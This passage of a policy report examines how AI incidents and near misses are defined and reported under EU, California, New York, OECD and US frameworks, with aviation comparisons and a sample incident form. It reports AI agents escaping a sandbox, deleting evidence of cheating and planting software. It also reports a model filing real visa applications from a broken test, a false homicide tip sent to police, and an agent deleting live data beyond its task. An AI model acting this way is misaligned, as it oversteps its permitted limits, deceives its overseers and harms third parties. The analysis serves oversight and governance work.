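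The critics seem to have the better argument, but the dispute continues. In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) argues that humanity may underestimate the rate of natural global catastrophes. He adds that a catastrophe may be long overdue, so a surprisingly small human action could set it off.

For near misses, the two positions differ over how much a run of survivals should reassure us. Suppose humanity has survived twenty close calls, any of which could have ended in extinction, and an analyst thinks the chance of extinction was equally likely to have been 1% every time or 10% every time. The chance of surviving all twenty would be 82% at the lower figure and 12% at the higher one. On Thomas's view, survival is evidence, and the analyst should now be about 87% confident in the lower figure. On the shadow view, the analyst should stay at 50%. Evidence from inside each event, such as how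 many safeguards were left, matters on both views.

No AI incident so far has come close to removing its observers, so the dispute doesn't affect how analysts should interpret past incidents in practice. Ordinary survivorship bias can still matter. Suppose 50 of 1,000 companies that use AI agents lose their records for good, and 40 of those go out of business. An insurer that surveys the 960 remaining companies will find ten losses, or about 1%, when the true figure is 5%. Unlike the survivors of a catastrophe, the insurer can check the original list to find out what happened to the other 40.

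## What an incident report should record and what the rules require

Insurers and regulators can learn only from the near misses that companies report, and the main AI laws require them to report very few. The company in the failed deletion example would have no duty to report it under the EU's AI Act or under California's or New York's laws on advanced AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

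### Laws that wait for harm

The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". An event qualifies if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition excludes near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares it with several others.

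Article 73 applies the definition to providers of high-risk AI systems. They have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days for anything else. In draft guidance from 2025, the European Commission interpreted "indirectly" to include an AI system that misreads a medical scan and leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. But the patient still has to come to harm, so the provider doesn't have to report the mistake if a second doctor notices it in time.

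Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Their incident reports must analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed or were bypassed, and describe related patterns, such as data on near misses. A near miss can therefore appear as background in a report on a later accident, but it doesn't trigger a report by itself.

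California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event qualify:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or changes or copies them, and this results in death or injury.
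2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out such behaviour are exempt.

Gomez and colleagues point out that only the fourth can apply before any harm occurs. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure over 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion.

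California requires a short incident report that gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model. None of these items requires the developer to explain what stopped the harm. Large developers report potential harm separately, through a process the state's emergency office describes in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. They must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries cover future risk, so a near miss will appear in one only if the developer uses it as evidence.

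New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and allows 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Legislators replaced the act's original definition of a safety incident with California's, which probably narrowed its coverage of near misses. The original definition set a high threshold for harm (100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage), but it also covered a model acting without a user's request if this gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of such harm.

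The OECD's common reporting framework is a voluntary format, so it doesn't require anyone to file a report. It covers hazards as well as incidents, so the failed deletion would fit, and reporters can use the OECD's term "serious AI hazard" to mark high potential harm. The definitions of "AI hazard" and "serious AI hazard" don't depend on what stopped the harm.

### A definition based on what the AI did

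In October 2026 three US agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI.) The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether or not anyone outside the organisation is affected.

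A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. The term is narrower than the usual "near miss" because what nearly happened is a loss of control, not necessarily harm. The failed deletion is arguably a full control incident, because the agent went outside its task when it sent a delete command to a live database. If the company decided that a rejected command hadn't compromised anything, the event would still be a near-miss, so the company would record it either way.

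The definition leaves out actions that an attacker directs. If someone had hidden instructions in a file to trick the agent into sending the same command, the agencies would not treat the agent's behaviour as the primary cause. A company that recorded only control incidents would therefore miss some events that could have been just as severe.

Under the practices, organisations should set up severity scores for both incidents and near-misses, but the design of those scores is left to future work. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST, 2026), a bulletin about a May workshop with more than 400 participants, also lists evidence collection and the sharing of incident information as work still to do.

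| Rule | Do near misses count? | What triggers a report | Potential severity | What stopped the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | Death or another listed serious harm | Not required | Not required, though the code covers failed safeguards |
| California's SB 53 | Only some cases of deception | One of four kinds of critical safety incident | Only if it is the reason the event qualifies | Not required |
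| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California | As in California |
| OECD framework | Yes, as hazards | Nothing (voluntary) | A hazard can be marked "serious" | Not part of the definitions |
| US practices | Yes, if control was nearly lost | Uninstructed action that compromises controls (voluntary) | Organisations set their own scores | Not a separate item, but part of a thorough root-cause analysis |

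### The Hugging Face attack and California's threshold

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, told a hearing on August 10 that the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under state law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED had interpreted the law the same way in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The public learned the details from the companies and from outside investigators.

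The legal research group LawAI was less sure, calling the answer "far from clear" under the laws of California, New York and Illinois. In California, the doubt seems to concern the fourth kind of event, since the first three require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The agents' attempts to delete evidence of cheating and to plant altered software look like efforts to deceive the developer. The test was designed to measure hacking, not deception of the company running it, so the exemption for tests may not apply. But the event counts only if the deception also shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer is usually the first to judge whether it did.

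OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara. But the EU's rules did not require an independent investigation or require OpenAI to share what it learned with other developers.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that, after the attack, OpenAI asked for a tougher version of SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), Wiener argues that the veto was a mistake.

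### Twenty visa applications

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed some much milder events. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department had not processed any of them when Anthropic found them.

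A law that applies only after serious harm would not cover this incident. Under the US practices, it looks like a clear control incident, because the model left a practice environment and acted on a live government system without being told to.

The credible worst case is modest. Officials might have wasted time on the applications, but incomplete ones were unlikely to get far. A good report would rate the event's counterfactual severity as low but still record it for what it suggests about the model. Given a broken test, the model carried on with a real system, much as Claude models did in the four hacking incidents Anthropic had already disclosed. The same behaviour could cause financial losses on a website that moves money.

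The applications also raise the question of whether a repeated failure counts as one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved. The State Department received twenty forms, so twenty is the right number for describing the effect on the department. The number of separate test runs matters more for estimating how often the model does this. If one faulty test setup produced all 19 applications in August, they are closer to one event than to 19. A report should give both the number of applications and the number of separate test runs.

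Anthropic disclosed several other kinds of unintended action, including running commands through basic software flaws and getting around restrictions on public data. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) describes a homicide tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to a police department, in which the model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." Anthropic judged these events less severe than its earlier incidents, which is fair if severity means the harm actually done. But the credible worst case is worse for a false homicide tip than for an incomplete visa form, because detectives could have pursued an innocent person.

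The tip also shows a weakness in reporting deadlines that start at discovery. The model sent it to police in Philadelphia in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard in early October. They complained of a delay of about two months, but nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so such a deadline would have made little difference. A report should therefore record when the event happened, when someone noticed it, and when the affected party heard.

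The disclosure soon led the White House's AI task force to say that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) and Hoefer. Days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for such reports. Developers still needed to know which events to report, what to include and what would happen to the information.

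### Proposals for wider reporting

GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's four hacking incidents all happened during tests, so a rule limited to products on sale would not have covered any of them. GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, including near misses, and rules on what data developers must preserve.

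It also proposes more reliable attribution, so that victims can find out whose agent reached them. Hugging Face, for example, had to publish its first account of the attack without knowing whose model was responsible. The remaining proposals are to test a safe harbour, which would give some legal protection to developers that report early and candidly, and to require developers to plan fixes, show they have made them and share the lessons.

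Gomez and colleagues propose that some events should trigger escalation automatically, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm. They base this on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any case of smallpox. For AI, the list would include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over an AI system. They argue that automatic escalation is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the resulting harm. For example, a developer whose weights have been stolen may never learn what the thieves did with them.

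They would also group small events that share a cause, as EU rules on financial technology already do. Ten unapproved delete commands would then be assessed together, even if each seemed too minor to report.

Their trial on ten cases also shows the limits of adding a near-miss criterion. The criterion caught the exposed database on a platform for AI agents, but the framework discarded an alleged ricin plot that they had labelled a near miss. Discarding the plot meant only that it needed no international response, so a national regulator might still want a record of it.

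Sidhu and colleagues focus more on the quality of the underlying records. They found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although other high-risk industries have such systems. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A reporting scheme that accepted only automatic alerts would have missed these. For each event, they recommend preserving what the agent did, what permissions it had, and organisational details such as documented safeguards and approval procedures. In the failed deletion, the database log includes the command but probably not who switched off the approval step or why.

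California may be able to widen its rules without a new law. According to a copy of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, the emergency office can designate federal laws, regulations or guidance whose incident reporting standards are equivalent to California's or stricter. The October practices could in principle qualify if their reporting terms met that standard. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into effect, says California needs to ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

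### Four objections

One objection is that agents make many small mistakes, and having to analyse them all could take time that safety staff need for other work. Nuclear practice suggests filtering the reports first, since the NRC's laboratory screens out most event reports before anyone does a detailed calculation. Suppose a developer has 100 near misses a year, a short form takes an hour and a full analysis takes 24 hours. Fully analysing every near miss would take 2,400 hours. Filling in the short form for all of them and fully analysing only the ten most serious would take 340 hours.

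A report should keep facts and estimates separate because critics can also object that describing harm that never happened is speculation. Anyone with the logs can check a fact such as "the token had expired", while an estimate such as "the chance of permanent loss was about 3%" depends on assumptions. A report that states those assumptions is less speculative than one that calls an event "minor" without explanation, because "minor" also involves a judgement about what could have happened.

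The incentive to understate is harder to deal with, because the company grading the event often has something to lose from a high grade. Suppose a law required a report whenever the chance of a serious loss was above 1%. The failed deletion, at 2.7%, would have to be reported. If the company described the expired token as a reliable access control, the estimate would fall well below 1% and the company would not have to report the event.

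A legal duty to report would work better if it depended on facts that are harder to dispute than a probability of harm, such as whether an agent took an uninstructed action on a live system while a required safeguard was off. Companies could still argue about words such as "significant" in the US definition of a control incident, but they would have less room to do so. Regulators would then use the estimate of potential harm to decide how much attention a report gets, not whether a company must file one. They could also regrade a random sample of reports.

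Legal exposure may discourage candour the most. Hoefer points out that a frank report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor by showing what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. Estimating how much worse the incident could have been adds to this risk. Suppose a report says that, if two safeguards shared a weakness, there was a 14% chance of losing every customer's records. That sentence would look terrible in court if the company still had not fixed the weakness a year later. This gives the company a reason to fix the weakness, but also to leave the estimate out of the report.

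SB 53 partly addresses this concern by exempting incident reports from California's public records law, which keeps the public from requesting them. The exemption does not stop the state from using what it learns.

### What aviation's confidential schemes achieved

Aviation has dealt with the fear of punishment for fifty years. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to descend. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same area and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

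The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975. Many pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which does not regulate airlines, took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes details that could identify the reporter. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but not if the violation involved a crime or an accident.

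NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected well over a million reports, which is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes if they trust the recipient. NASA uses the reports to alert whoever can fix a hazard, such as an airport with confusing signs or a manufacturer with a misleading display.

It is much harder to show how many accidents the scheme prevented. Flying became far safer over the same decades, but aircraft, training and air traffic control improved too. After the TWA crash, the FAA also required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't measure how often a type of mistake happens.

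Official investigations of aviation incidents also follow a no-blame principle, which Gomez and colleagues trace to the UN aviation agency's rules. The results of these investigations are easier to measure, since most of the British cases that led to safety recommendations fell short of an accident.

Two features would carry over to AI fairly easily. First, the body that receives confidential reports should not be the one that imposes fines. NIST is a plausible host in the United States because it sets standards and does not license AI developers. Second, the protection should cover honest mistakes but not deliberate violations or concealment. Wei and Heim, who studied reporting schemes in nine safety-critical industries, also consider the choice between regulators and other agencies, and how mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels can work together.

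Deciding whom to protect is harder. NASA's scheme mainly protects individuals, while the safe harbour that GovAI wants to test would protect developers. Protecting the engineer who mistakenly switched off the approval step would make it easier to learn why it happened. Protecting the company from all liability could let it escape the consequences of carelessness by filing a report. A reasonable compromise would stop courts from treating the report's estimates as an admission of fault, but leave the logs and the company's conduct open to examination.

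### A one-page report

The form below contains the information an analyst needs to grade an incident and an outsider needs to check the grade. The entries describe the failed deletion. Their figures come from the event tree, and some details about dates and graders are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What happened | An agent told to clear test data sent a delete command to the live customer database. |
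| Dates | Happened Monday. An engineer reading the access log found it Wednesday. Management heard Thursday. |
| Number of events | One command, in one run |
| Harm done | None |
| Credible worst case | Permanent loss of customer records, costing about $20 million |
| Probability | About 3%, probably between 1% and 5%. About 14% if the alarm and backup depend on the same storage system, which nobody has checked yet |
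| Expected harm | About $0.7 million |
| Held fixed | The model, its task and permissions, and the missing approval step |
| Allowed to vary | Whether the token was valid, whether the agent tried again, and whether the alarm and backup worked |
| Left out | Harm to patients, because no customer is a hospital. Review this if one signs up. |
| Graders | Four engineers who don't work on the agent, grading separately |
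| What they knew | Everything up to the command, but not the outcome. They learned it after signing and changed nothing. |
| Kept for replay | Full message history, the agent's files, exact model version and settings, database logs, and a list of services the agent could reach |
| Next steps | Find out why the approval step was off, stop anyone from switching it off, and test it. Check the storage system. |

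A second table lists every point at which something stopped the event or could have stopped it. A colleague should complete this table after the graders have signed, because it reveals the outcome.

| Possible stop | Type | What it did | Evidence of reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval step | Designed safeguard | Nothing, because it was off | Believed to catch nine in ten dangerous commands when on |
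| Expired token | Chance | Stopped the command | Company records: tokens are valid 90% of the time |
| Agent gave up | Own choice or lack of ability, not yet known | Ended the event | No replays yet. Assumed 20% chance of getting a new token |
| Alarm | Designed safeguard | Not needed | Tested: fails 30% of the time |
| Backup | Designed safeguard | Not needed | Tested: restore fails 10% of the time |

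For minor events, the company could fill in only the table of stops and the first five rows of the form, then complete the rest if the event looks serious or keeps happening.

A reader who disagrees with the company can change one entry and recalculate. For example, a regulator who thinks restores fail 20% of the time would get a 5.4% chance of permanent loss, double the company's estimate.
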